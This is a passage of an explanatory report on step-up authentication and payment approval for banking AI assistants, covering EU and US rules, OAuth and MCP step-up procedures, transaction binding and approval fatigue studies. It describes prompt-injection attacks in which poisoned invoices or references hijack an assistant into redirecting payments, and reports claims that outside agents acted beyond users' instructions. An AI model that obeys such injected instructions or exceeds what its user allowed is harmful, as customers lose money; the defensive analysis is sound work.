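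Prompting on every change would produce 5,000 prompts a month, compared with 1,000 if the bank prompted only on the high-risk requests. If 2% of honest customers fail the check because of a flat battery or a failed face scan, the first policy would block about 100 legitimate requests a month and the second about 20. Customers who see frequent prompts may also start approving them without reading.

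Against that, the bank has to set the fraud that the extra 4,000 prompts would stop. A prompt is worthwhile when

p × e × L > c

where p is the chance that the request comes from an impostor, e is the share of impostors the check stops, L is the loss if the request goes through, and c is what the prompt costs an honest customer in time and annoyance. With invented but plausible values, take c as 20p and e as 90%. If one minor change in 2,000 comes from an impostor and costs £20 to put right, a prompt saves 0.9p on average, so it isn't worth showing. If one high-risk request in 200 comes from an impostor and the loss is £2,000, a prompt saves £9.

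The gap between those two results is wide enough that the exact values hardly matter, but sorting errors matter more. If 1% of the changes classed as "minor" were actually dangerous, such as raising a payment limit, 40 dangerous changes would go through unchecked every month. A bank that is unsure about its list should probably prompt too often at first and remove prompts as it learns.

### Fixed lists and risk scores

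The table of triggers is a fixed list, and any match produces a prompt. A risk score instead adds the signals together. A bank might give 30 points for a new payee, 40 for an unfamiliar phone, 40 for a password reset in the past week and 20 for an unusually large amount, and ask for proof at 50 or above. A £60 payment to a new payee from Ana's usual phone would score 30 and need no prompt. The same payment two days after a password reset would score 70 and produce one.

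Scoring should mean fewer prompts for the same protection, because it can let through payments to the many new payees who are legitimate, such as a plumber or a cousin. It can also catch an unusual payment that falls just under every fixed limit. Banks usually train a statistical model on past fraud instead of assigning points by hand.

A fixed list has two advantages that matter more with an assistant. Testers can check every line, whereas a score can let a dangerous request through for reasons nobody anticipated. Customers can also learn the list, and someone who knows that the bank always asks for stronger authentication before adding a payee, and never before showing a balance, has some chance of recognizing a false login request like the one Blue41 planted.

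The assistant also removes some of the evidence used in scoring. The US guidance includes software that recognizes customers by how they swipe, tap and type. When an assistant fills in the payment, the bank sees one typed sentence and a button press. A scoring model trained on customers who filled in forms themselves may score these payments inaccurately, at least until the bank has enough data from assistant sessions.

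The best arrangement is probably a short fixed list of actions that require stronger authentication as the minimum, plus a risk score that can add prompts but never cancel one for an access change. A bank could let the score waive the prompt for small payments to new payees, but it would then need to cap the total of those payments.

### Small payments that add up

Suppose a bank requires stronger authentication only for payments of €30 or more, and an injected instruction makes an assistant with payment powers send €29 again and again. None of these payments triggers a prompt. If the bank also requires authentication when total payments since the last check would exceed €100, the fourth €29 payment triggers one.

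| Payment | Amount | Total, counting this payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €29 | €29 | Goes through |
| 2 | €29 | €58 | Goes through |
| 3 | €29 | €87 | Goes through |
| 4 | €29 | €116 | Needs fresh authentication |

The loss stops at €87, unless the customer approves the fourth payment.

It is safer to reset the total only when the customer approves a payment after seeing what has already gone out. If every login reset it, an attacker who waited for Ana to open the app each morning could take €87 a day, or €2,610 over 30 days. The total should also cover all the customer's accounts and every program that can pay from them, because otherwise each assistant would have its own allowance.

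A program, unlike a person, can also send four payments at the same instant. If the bank's software checks all four against the old total before recording any of them, they all pass. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each amount before checking the next payment.

The same reasoning applies to information. If exporting a year of statements requires fresh authentication but exporting one month doesn't, an assistant can get around the rule by making twelve requests. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the total across requests "aggregation bounds" and identify their absence as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms. For payments, at least, a bank can start from the daily limits it already has.

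### What the rules require

The EU has the strictest rules of the three sets discussed here. Its second Payment Services Directive binds banks and other payment providers throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They must apply strong customer authentication when a customer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The last category is broad enough to cover most access changes. Strong authentication requires at least two independent proofs of different types: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, or something the customer is, such as a fingerprint.

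Technical standards under the directive list exemptions that a bank may choose to use. Three are directly relevant to an assistant.

- **Viewing an account.** A customer can see balances and the last 90 days of payments without strong authentication, provided they have passed it within the past 180 days. Last month's food spending fits. A year of statements doesn't, so the customer must have logged in with strong authentication.
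- **Small payments.** Remote payments of up to €30 are exempt until they reach €100 in total, or five in a row, since the last strong authentication. The bank can choose which of the two limits to apply. With the count of five, €145 could leave in payments of €29. The standards also refer to the total of *previous* payments, so a bank that left out the payment being requested would stop the fifth €29 payment instead of the fourth.
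- **Trusted payees.** Customers can keep a list of payees they trust and pay them without a new check, but adding someone to the list requires strong authentication. Ana's landlord could be on it.

Another exemption, based on risk scoring, lets a provider with a low enough fraud rate skip the check for remote payments of up to €500 that it rates as low-risk. Providers that use an exemption are liable for any resulting unauthorized payment, so they have a reason not to apply it too broadly. The standards also require online sessions to end after five minutes of customer inactivity, so someone who stops to read a long answer may have to log in again.

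A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law, but it had not been enacted by early December 2026. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal in April (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, with the final vote due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, the regulation leaves the requirement for multiple factors unchanged and gives more detail on how the exemptions for small payments, trusted payees and risk analysis should work. A bank that designs its triggers around the current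 rules therefore probably won't have to start again.

In the United States, the FFIEC guidance states that it imposes no new regulatory requirements, although the general safety standards it helps banks meet are binding. It sets no amounts and advises banks to assess their own risks, but it concludes that single-factor authentication is inadequate for high-risk transactions, even alongside other protections. Its examples match most of the triggers in the table and include stronger authentication for changes to an address, password or registered device; limits on the value and number of payments; restrictions on which devices can add payees; and a new login after a period of inactivity.

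The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives time limits for sessions in SP 800-63B-4, the 2025 edition of its authentication guidelines. The guidelines apply to federal agencies' online services, and banks can follow them voluntarily. At the middle of three assurance levels, which requires two factors, users should authenticate again at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. After an idle period, a password or fingerprint alone can be enough to resume. At the highest level, users must authenticate again at least every 12 hours and should do so after 15 minutes of inactivity. Because these limits govern how long a session lasts, a bank that adopted them and nothing else could let someone with a 50-minute-old session send money to a new payee without authenticating again.

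| Source | Force | When it calls for fresh proof | Covers AI assistants specifically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive and standards | Binding on payment providers | Account access, payments and risky remote actions, with exemptions | No |
| FFIEC | Advisory for US financial institutions | High-risk transactions and account changes, as each bank's risk assessment decides | No |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Applies to US federal agencies, voluntary for banks | After set periods | No |
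| Consumer Reports | Voluntary | Transfers and changes to account details | Yes |

The three official sources apply to an assistant's actions only because they cover those actions regardless of who performs them. In Europe, for example, a payment needs strong authentication whether the customer or an assistant fills in the form. This works well enough for a bank's own assistant, since the customer is there to respond. The Consumer Reports standard is written specifically for AI products and is stricter about irreversible payments. It requires explicit confirmation in several steps for large or irreversible actions, and also a cooling-off period for irreversible payments above a threshold.

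### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Europe's rules have produced unusually detailed data on whether stronger authentication works. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers payments up to the end of 2024. Fraud that year came to €4.2 billion, up 17% from 2023, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Strong authentication appears to have worked for card payments. Within the European Economic Area, the fraud rate was twice as high for payments made without it as for payments made with it. When the recipient was elsewhere, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

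Among credit transfers, which are payments between bank accounts, those with strong authentication had, by contrast, a higher fraud rate than those without it. This result seems more relevant to an assistant that pays a landlord, because that payment is a credit transfer. A careless reader could conclude from it that the checks are useless or even harmful.

The EBA and ECB reject that reading because banks check the large and risky transfers rather than a random selection. They mostly exempt kinds of transfers that criminals have little use for, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. Those two kinds and payments to trusted payees make up about 70% of the exemptions for remote transfers.

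A useful check can look harmful if a bank applies it only to risky transfers. Suppose 2% of risky transfers would be fraudulent without the check, and 0.1% of low-risk transfers are fraudulent. If the check stops half the fraud among risky transfers, the recorded fraud rate will be 1% for checked transfers and 0.1% for unchecked ones, even though the check worked.

The card figures have the same weakness, although here it may make the check look more effective than it is. For example, payments without strong authentication include many that merchants start themselves, and these may differ in risk for other reasons. The consistent gap in card fraud is decent evidence that strong authentication helps, but a fraud rate "twice as high" without it does not show that the check halves fraud. A bank could get a better estimate by varying its own threshold at random among similar customers. Comparing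 payments just under and just over €30 would be less reliable, because fraudsters who know the threshold will choose amounts just below it.

Some signs suggest that fraudsters look for exemptions. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up about 0.11% of the value of remote card payments exempted as small, and about 0.08% of those exempted after a risk analysis. The rate for all remote card payments in 2024 was 0.091%. These figures are consistent with risk scoring identifying safe payments better than a fixed limit on the amount does, though the two exemptions also cover different kinds of purchase. Transfers exempted because the payee was trusted also had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers in general.

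### When the customer is deceived

Suppose a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud team and tells Ana that criminals are inside her account and she has to move her savings to a "safe account" at once. Ana asks the assistant to draft the payment. The payee is new and the amount is large, so the bank asks for her fingerprint, and she gives it. Every control has worked, since Ana is the account holder, the payment is within her role, and she did ask for it, but the money still goes to the caller.

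Manipulation of the payer, in which a criminal persuades the customer to make the payment, is now the main form of fraud in European credit transfers. The EBA and ECB found that it accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Fraudulent transfers as a whole grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, so these scams must have risen from about €1.3 billion to almost €1.9 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. In announcing the report, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers needs new approaches.

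Fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by more than a quarter to €180 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) urged banks to look harder at payments made with a valid login or the customer's approval.

A fraud victim can be worse off if the payment passed strong authentication. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every strongly authenticated payment as authorized by the customer, though they point out that authentication doesn't automatically establish authorization. A bank that adds prompts to its assistant could therefore reduce its own losses more than its customers', so it should count the two separately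 when judging whether the prompts work.

Other measures have to deal with deception. A cooling-off period gives Ana time to call a relative or the bank's real number, and scammers who rely on urgency can't easily wait a day. The delay is a problem for people with a real deadline, such as for a house deposit, so it makes most sense for large first payments to a payee. Checking that the payee's name matches the account can also help, although a scammer may have prepared the victim to expect a different name. A risk score may flag the payment because Ana has never before moved her savings all at once.

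Before the customer reaches the payment screen, the assistant might help by asking why she is making the payment and warning her that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. But scammers already coach victims on what to tell bank staff, and could coach them on what to type. The warning is worth giving because it takes so little effort, but the bank shouldn't relax any other control because of her answer.

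The new EU regulation would shift some of the loss to banks. According to The Portugal Brief, banks would have to check the payee's name on every transfer and, subject to conditions, refund customers within 15 business days if someone posing as their bank deceived them. Ana would probably qualify for a refund, but someone who sent the same amount to a fake landlord might not, because that criminal didn't pose as the bank.

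## Carrying out the check so that the assistant cannot steer it

When the bank's rules require fresh proof of Ana's identity, ordinary software has to collect it. If the assistant ran the check, an injected instruction could make it skip the check, describe the payment falsely or use Ana's approval for a different payment. The assistant can draft the payment but should have no part in the steps that follow.

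### One payment under RFC 9470

RFC 9470, *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), is an internet standard that lets a bank's systems refuse a request and specify the authentication they need before accepting it. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework for issuing access tokens.

Suppose Ana logs in at 9:00 with her passcode. At 9:40 she asks the assistant to pay her landlord £900, checks the draft and presses the pay button. The bank requires two-factor authentication within the past five minutes for a payment of this size.

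1. The app sends the payment to the bank's payment system, along with the access token from Ana's login.
2. The payment system finds that the token rests on a passcode entered 40 minutes ago. It refuses the request with the status code 401 and the error "insufficient_user_authentication". The refusal also contains two values. The first, "acr_values", names the required strength, which this bank calls "two-factor". The second, "max_age", is the greatest permitted age of the authentication in seconds, here 300.
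3. The app opens the bank's login service and passes on both values.
4. Ana uses her fingerprint to unlock a key stored on her phone, which gives the bank two factors. The login service issues a new token that records how and when she authenticated.
5. The app sends the payment again with the new token.
6. The payment system checks the strength and the time, then accepts the payment.

The app sends the payment, so the model takes no part in these steps. The new token should also stay with the app, because an assistant that obtained it could use it for any payment within the token's scope over the next five minutes.

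Apps can often renew a token without involving the customer. Renewal doesn't change the recorded time of authentication, so a token that the app renewed at 9:39 still shows that Ana logged in at 9:00. Renewing the token therefore can't make her login look recent, however long the assistant keeps working.

If Ana fails the check, the login service should return an error instead of another weak token. Bertocci and Campbell recommend this because the app could otherwise keep collecting weak tokens that the payment system rejects. They also note that when the stronger token is short-lived, it may be better for an app to keep the old one for routine requests, so Ana could still check her balance without another prompt.

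The standard lets the bank decide when to ask and which methods count. It also warns that a refusal can reveal information. If only the wealthiest customers had to meet the highest level, an attacker could use the refusals to find them. The payment system should therefore confirm that a token is valid before explaining why it refused the request.

### A different "step-up" in the Model Context Protocol

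The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools, has its own step-up procedure, but it deals with missing permissions. MCP's *Authorization*, part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, says that when a token lacks a scope that a tool needs, the server refuses with "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes required. The client, the software that runs the assistant, then requests a token with wider scopes and tries again.

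| | RFC 9470 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Step-up authentication | Step-up authorization |
| What is wrong | The customer's last authentication is too old or too weak | The token lacks a permission |
| Refusal | 401, "insufficient_user_authentication" | 403, "insufficient_scope" |
| What the refusal asks for | A strength, a maximum age or both | One or more scopes |
| Remedy | The customer authenticates again | The login service grants wider scopes |

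The MCP specification does not list RFC 9470 among the standards it builds on. The project's draft at the end of October 2026 still described step-up only in terms of scopes, according to the Model Context Protocol website. *MCP* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells login software, argues that leaving out authentication was a deliberate choice to keep the standard simple, but that the omission matters more as agents do riskier work.

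Suppose Ana's bank does let its assistant make payments, and she grants it that permission at 9:00. At noon she leaves her unlocked phone on a café table. Whoever picks it up can ask the assistant to make a payment. The token already has every scope the payment needs, so MCP's procedure never starts. As WorkOS explains, a permission lasts until someone withdraws it, while the evidence that the customer is present weakens over time. This gap is larger for assistants than for ordinary apps because an assistant may work unattended, or pause overnight and resume with the previous day's login.

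Confusing the two procedures can widen the client's access. If a bank answered an old login with "insufficient_scope", the client would request more permissions. Clients that follow MCP also request the new scopes together with those they requested before, so a payment permission obtained for one task may carry over into later ones. A bank that controls its own app and login service can avoid this by using RFC 9470 for payments, even if its assistant reaches the tools through MCP.

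MCP can send the customer to a web page that the client can't inspect, and a bank could ask for fresh proof of identity there. The bank would have to verify who opened the page. WorkOS describes an attack, taken from the specification, in which Alice starts the process and tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob completes the process, thinking he started it, and Alice gets the resulting access.

### Tying an approval to one payment

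With RFC 9470, the bank can check that Ana authenticated recently, but not what she approved. Her new token would also pass the check for a second payment to any payee at 9:43. Transaction binding prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact payee and amount Ana saw, as EU rules already require for remote payments.

When Ana presses the button, the bank's software saves a record with the payee's account number, the amount and the account the money comes from. The app displays the payee and amount from that record on a screen the assistant can't write to. If the chat displayed them instead, a hijacked assistant could write "£900 to your landlord" above a payment to someone else. After Ana authenticates, the software attaches her approval to the record. The approval works only once and expires after, say, two minutes.

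*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval screens for AI agents, recommends the same approach. The screen should show the action as trusted software recorded it, and the software should check again if any detail changes after the review. WorkOS would also record when the person authenticated, in case someone later asks who approved the payment and how the bank knew.

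Suppose a bank lets the assistant submit a payment after Ana approves it, and malicious instructions in an invoice have hijacked the assistant. Ana approves a £900 payment to her landlord's account, which ends in 3301. The attacker's account ends in 7718.

| What the hijacked assistant does | Approval not tied to the payment | Approval tied to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the payee to 7718 after Ana approves | The attacker gets £900 | Refused, because the account number differs |
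| Raises the amount to £9,000 | The landlord gets £9,000 | Refused, because the amount differs |
| Submits the payment twice | The landlord gets £1,800 | The second payment is refused |
| Saves the approval for next week | The payment goes through | Refused, because the approval has expired |
| Puts 7718 in the draft before Ana approves | The attacker gets £900 if Ana doesn't notice | The attacker gets £900 if Ana doesn't notice |

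Binding doesn't help in the last case because Ana's approval matches the wrong payment exactly.

The record must contain the account number itself, not just a label such as "Landlord". In Alhindi's experiment with payment agents, an injected note led one agent to change a supplier's saved bank details. If Ana's approval covered only the label, an assistant that could edit saved payees could redirect her money without invalidating the approval. It is simpler still for the bank to pay directly from the saved record once Ana approves it, because the assistant then never submits a second version that could differ from the first.

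### SMS codes, app approval and passkeys

Many banks still send a code by text message, which the customer types in to approve a payment. But the customer can type it anywhere, including into the chat. Suppose an attacker has logged in with Ana's stolen password and started a payment, and Ana sees a false request, like the one Blue41 planted, to enter her code "to verify her identity". Tying the code to a payment does not prevent this fraud, because the payment is the attacker's. If the bank's message names the payee, Ana could spot the fraud by reading it.

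*Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (Haupert, 2019), a German thesis on mobile banking security, points out that iPhones can offer to fill in the code from the bank's message. The suggestion shows the amount but not the payee, so a customer may never open the message and see who is being paid. Malware can also steal codes. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) describes the Eurograbber attack of 2012, which infected both computers and phones, intercepted the codes and took more than €36 million from 30,000 customers.

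With app approval, the bank sends the payment details to its own app, where the customer approves them with a fingerprint or PIN, so there is no code to paste. But if the customer also starts the payment on that phone, malware on it may be able to tamper with both steps. *AppTAN (In)Security*, from the German university FAU, demonstrates this against an approval app used by savings banks, with an attack that captures and alters customers' transfers. Using a second device makes this harder. In one method described by cnlab (2025), the customer scans an image in the computer's browser with a phone, then checks the payment on the phone.

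An injection that controls only the model can't change the app's approval screen. Approving on the same phone is therefore a reasonable defence against a hijacked assistant, though a weaker one against an infected phone.

A passkey is a cryptographic key that the customer's device will use only with the website or app that registered it. A fake login page gets nothing useful from it, and the customer has no code to give away. But an ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show the payee or the amount, so the bank's app has to display them and link the passkey result to the saved payment.

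| Method | Can the customer paste it into the chat? | Does it show the payment? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS code | Yes | If the bank includes the details | The customer gives the code away, or malware steals it |
| App approval | No | Yes | The customer approves without reading, or malware controls the phone |
| Passkey | No | Only if the bank's app adds the details | As with app approval |

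For an assistant, a passkey combined with the bank's own payment screen looks like the best choice, but it still depends on the customer's attention. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposed adding a second device, which shows the payment, to the technology behind passkeys. It proved that if the customer compares the details, an attacker would have to control both devices to alter a payment. If the customer presses confirm without comparing them, controlling the first device is enough.

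### Do people notice altered payment details?

Customers often miss errors in the payment details they are asked to confirm. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) ran an early experiment on this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. According to Haupert, 92 participants made ten simulated payments each, with emails standing in for text messages. When one digit of the account number in the message was wrong, 61% missed it, and when five of the eight digits were wrong, 21% did. Some participants dropped out, and all knew the study was about security, which probably made them more careful than usual.

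Haupert later tested 100 employees of a German software company, who believed they were assessing how easy the approval methods were to use. Each paid two invoices. For the second, they used the same type of approval as at their own bank, while a hidden browser extension replaced the payee's account number. The text message, card reader or app used to approve the payment showed the false number, which differed from the one on the invoice in 16 of 22 characters.

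Of the 100 participants, 82 approved it, including 92% of the 48 people who used text messages, 77% of the 31 with card readers and 67% of the 21 with an approval app. Participants had chosen these methods at their own banks, so the differences may reflect who uses each method. Working in technology offered limited protection, since 77% of the 74 participants with IT jobs missed the change.

Software recorded whether participants looked at the invoice again before approving.

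| Looked at the invoice again | Participants | Approved the altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| For both payments | 11 | 2 |
| For the second only | 8 | 3 |
| For the first only | 24 | 21 |
| For neither | 57 | 56 |

Twenty-four people checked only the first payment. For the second, the computer screen repeated the payment details, as many German banks' websites did, but with the false account number, so anyone who compared the phone with the screen would have found that they matched. Haupert concludes that the repeated details misled people. That is plausible, but the second payment also came later and used a more familiar method, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The published version, *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019), emphasizes the simpler finding that most participants didn't verify their payments at all.

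People seem to notice altered payment details more often when a device also reads them aloud. Alhanahnah and Chadwick had ten students approve payments on a simulated device, with one digit altered in one payment. Seven missed the change when the device only displayed the details, and four when it also spoke them. In a larger online test, 12% of participants noticed changes with the display alone and 33% with speech. Only 413 of the 2,249 submissions were usable, and the researchers suspected that many of the remaining participants had clicked through quickly to get paid. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often real customers would notice a change, but the improvement with speech is encouraging.

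People seem to be better at catching altered payment details while they are still filling in the form than when they approve a finished payment. *IntegriScreen* (2020) tested a system in which a phone watches the computer screen as the user types, and simulated 56 attacks on 15 participants. In one type of attack, a payment detail changed after three seconds of inactivity, and only one participant failed to correct it. Participants were already looking back and forth between the source and the form, whereas someone approving a finished payment has to start a separate comparison.

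An assistant makes that comparison much harder. Participants in these experiments had the correct account number in front of them, but a customer who types "Pay my landlord" may never have looked it up. Haupert makes the same point about customers who use saved payment templates, who are unlikely to have the original invoice to hand. A bank's software can compare the 22-character account number with the one Ana paid last month, so the bank shouldn't rely on her to remember it.

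### Approval fatigue

People who use AI agents often stop reading approval requests. Of 16 users recruited for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three reported reading the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the action would do, and some reports involved both problems. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because people don't file reports when it works.

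A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a customer trusts the assistant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. If a bank relaxed its checks because Ana had approved 50 payments in a row, it might be relying on approvals she gave without reading the payment details.

Most of this evidence comes from agents that edit files and run commands. These agents can ask for approval far more often than a bank would, so bank customers should tire less. But Haupert's participants made only two payments, and most still didn't check them. Fatigue can't explain that, so asking less often won't solve the whole problem.

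### Fewer prompts, clearer screens and delays

Asking less often is still worthwhile, and a bank can do it without giving the assistant general permission to pay. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of existing systems that found users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated decisions they can't inspect. A narrow standing permission avoids both problems. Ana could authenticate once to allow payments of up to £900 a month to account 3301, and the bank's software would enforce all three limits. People seem willing to grant such permissions when the software makes it easy. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when using a system designed for this purpose as when using ordinary prompts. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction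 Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" reduces fatigue by quietly widening what the agent can do.

The evidence for clearer screens is better. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about a simulated agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had attached the full invoice data. Each participant saw one of four screens.

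| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

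Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real customers might do worse, because they would see far fewer bad requests and have less reason to expect one. They would probably also resent spending half a minute on every payment, which is another reason to save the detailed screen for unusual payments.

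A second experiment found a larger effect. *TxSum* (2025) split 20 people into two groups and showed them cryptocurrency transactions, either as raw data or with a plain explanation. The explanation raised the share of malicious transactions that people rejected from 36% to 88%, without making them reject more legitimate ones. But raw cryptocurrency data is very hard to read, so a bank that already shows a name and an amount has less room to improve.

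For Ana's rent, a useful screen might read: "This is not the account you usually pay. The number came from an invoice you uploaded today." The bank's software can write both sentences from its own records. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can undo an action, so the screen could add that the bank may be unable to recover the money. The heise online opinion piece *Banks vs. phishing* asks how an average customer is supposed to understand "2FA customer authentication" and suggests asking plainly what they want to do.

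The bank can also make the customer do part of the comparison. Alhanahnah and Chadwick favour a German card reader on which the customer retypes some of the payment details. The reader calculates a code from them, and the bank rejects the payment if the code doesn't match. A careless mistake then stops the payment, whereas carelessly pressing "accept" sends it. However, customers have to type more, and some payments fail. Haupert suggests a lighter version for saved payees, in which the app hides part of the account number and the customer fills it in. If Ana had to enter the last four digits, an attacker's account would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. She would need to get the digits from a trustworthy source such as her tenancy agreement, because copying them from the poisoned invoice would only confirm the attacker's number.

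The cooling-off period that helps against scams can also give an inattentive customer a second chance to stop a payment. The heise online piece proposes a compulsory pause before a bank activates a card for Apple Pay or registers a new approval device. For a new payee, the bank could hold the first payment for a day and send a notice with the name and amount to the contact details it already has. Ana could then cancel the payment before any money left. None of these experiments tested a delay, and customers who approve payments without reading them may ignore the notice too. The delay also gives the bank's fraud staff time to review the payment, and it doesn't slow later payments to the same account.

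## Outside AI agents that log in for the customer

Most of the limits described so far depend on the bank knowing that it is dealing with an assistant. If a customer gives her password to an outside agent, the agent's login looks like her own. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks announced that they were blocking such agents, though approved services could still read account data.

### What a shared password gives away

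Suppose Ana gives another company's agent her banking username and password and asks it to watch her spending. The agent logs in on the bank's website, which starts an ordinary session in her name, and reads the pages as she would. The agent has no token of its own, so the bank has no scope to check, and its records show only Ana.

Of the three sets of permissions that limit the bank's own assistant, only the customer's remains:

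allowed = customer

Ana wanted a spending summary, but an agent that logs in with her password can also export a year of statements or start a payment to someone new. An instruction hidden in a payment reference could make it try either. Ana can't limit her password to read-only access, and she can end the agent's access only by changing the password. The agent's company may also store a copy, so a thief who broke into that company could find many customers' passwords at once.

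Step-up authentication still partly works. A fingerprint prompt goes to Ana's phone, wherever the agent is running. But if the bank sends codes by text or email and the agent can read her messages, it can enter the code without her. Passkeys prevent this. They don't help much with lookups, though, if the agent runs on Ana's computer and takes over after she logs in, because she has then shared an open session instead of a password.

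### Connections that can read but not pay

With an authorized data connection, often called open banking, Ana never gives the agent her password. The outside app sends her to her bank's login page, where she sees which data the app is requesting and agrees to share it. The bank then gives the app a read-only token and refuses any payment request made with that token. Ana can cancel the connection without changing her password, and the bank's records show which company read her data.

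Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, gets financial data through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that Muse users can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information this way.

A read-only connection is much safer than sharing a password, but the bank still has to decide what the agent can read. In the United States, a company that has a customer's account number and the bank's routing number can pull money from the account by direct debit. The bank can instead supply a substitute number that works for only one app.

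Leaks are harder to prevent. Muse can send emails, so once it reads Ana's transactions, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for a leak. A bank can block outside links and images in its own chat, but it can't do so in Meta's product. The bank could leave payment references out of the data it shares unless the customer asks for them.

### What the companies announced in October 2026

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because of the risk to customers and to the bank. Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab followed with similar positions within a week. Most of the details are in Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, and Cohen (2026), *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*.

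| Company | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Data sharing through open banking providers | "Rogue agents" |
| Citi | Outside agents that log in or carry out transactions | Read-only access for certain open banking providers | Protecting accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Agents that move money | Reading balances through authorized connections | Unsettled liability |
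| Charles Schwab | Agents that log in as the client, and all movement of money | Balances, research and some trading through connections it controls | Lack of control over the agent |

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some services that let customers share their credentials so that agents can move money. He called the approach insecure, and the bank's executives warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

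Bank of America and JPMorgan both presented their restrictions as temporary. Bank of America is working out with agent developers who should bear a loss, and JPMorgan is building tools for safer access. Global News reported in *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* (2026) that several of Canada's biggest banks also announced bans.

Schwab went further than the banks in building an alternative. Its trial, described in EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), lets traders connect one AI model through the Model Context Protocol. Schwab handles the login itself and bars the model from moving funds. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said a growing number of clients already trade through language models.

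Barring withdrawals doesn't limit what a client can lose by trading. A hijacked agent could buy a thinly traded share at an inflated price, perhaps from the attacker. Scalable Capital, a German bank that opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, requires users to approve each trade and doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdrawals. According to Cohen, the US brokerage Robinhood announced in May that customers could let outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer's approval for each one.

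### The report that agents were already inside

In *Scoop*, published on the news site Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that major US banks were finding unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Unnamed sources told Mills that these agents had generally logged in with the customer's permission and password, but that some agents had phoned call centres or had seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

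The banks confirmed much less. A Chase spokesperson told Axios that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Sources said Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents, but the bank said it had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Axios also named Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risks, but didn't say that each had found an agent in an account.

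According to EconoTimes, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) cited two people who confirmed that major banks had been blocking agents. Their confirmation supports the account of the restrictions, but not the claim that agents exceeded their instructions.

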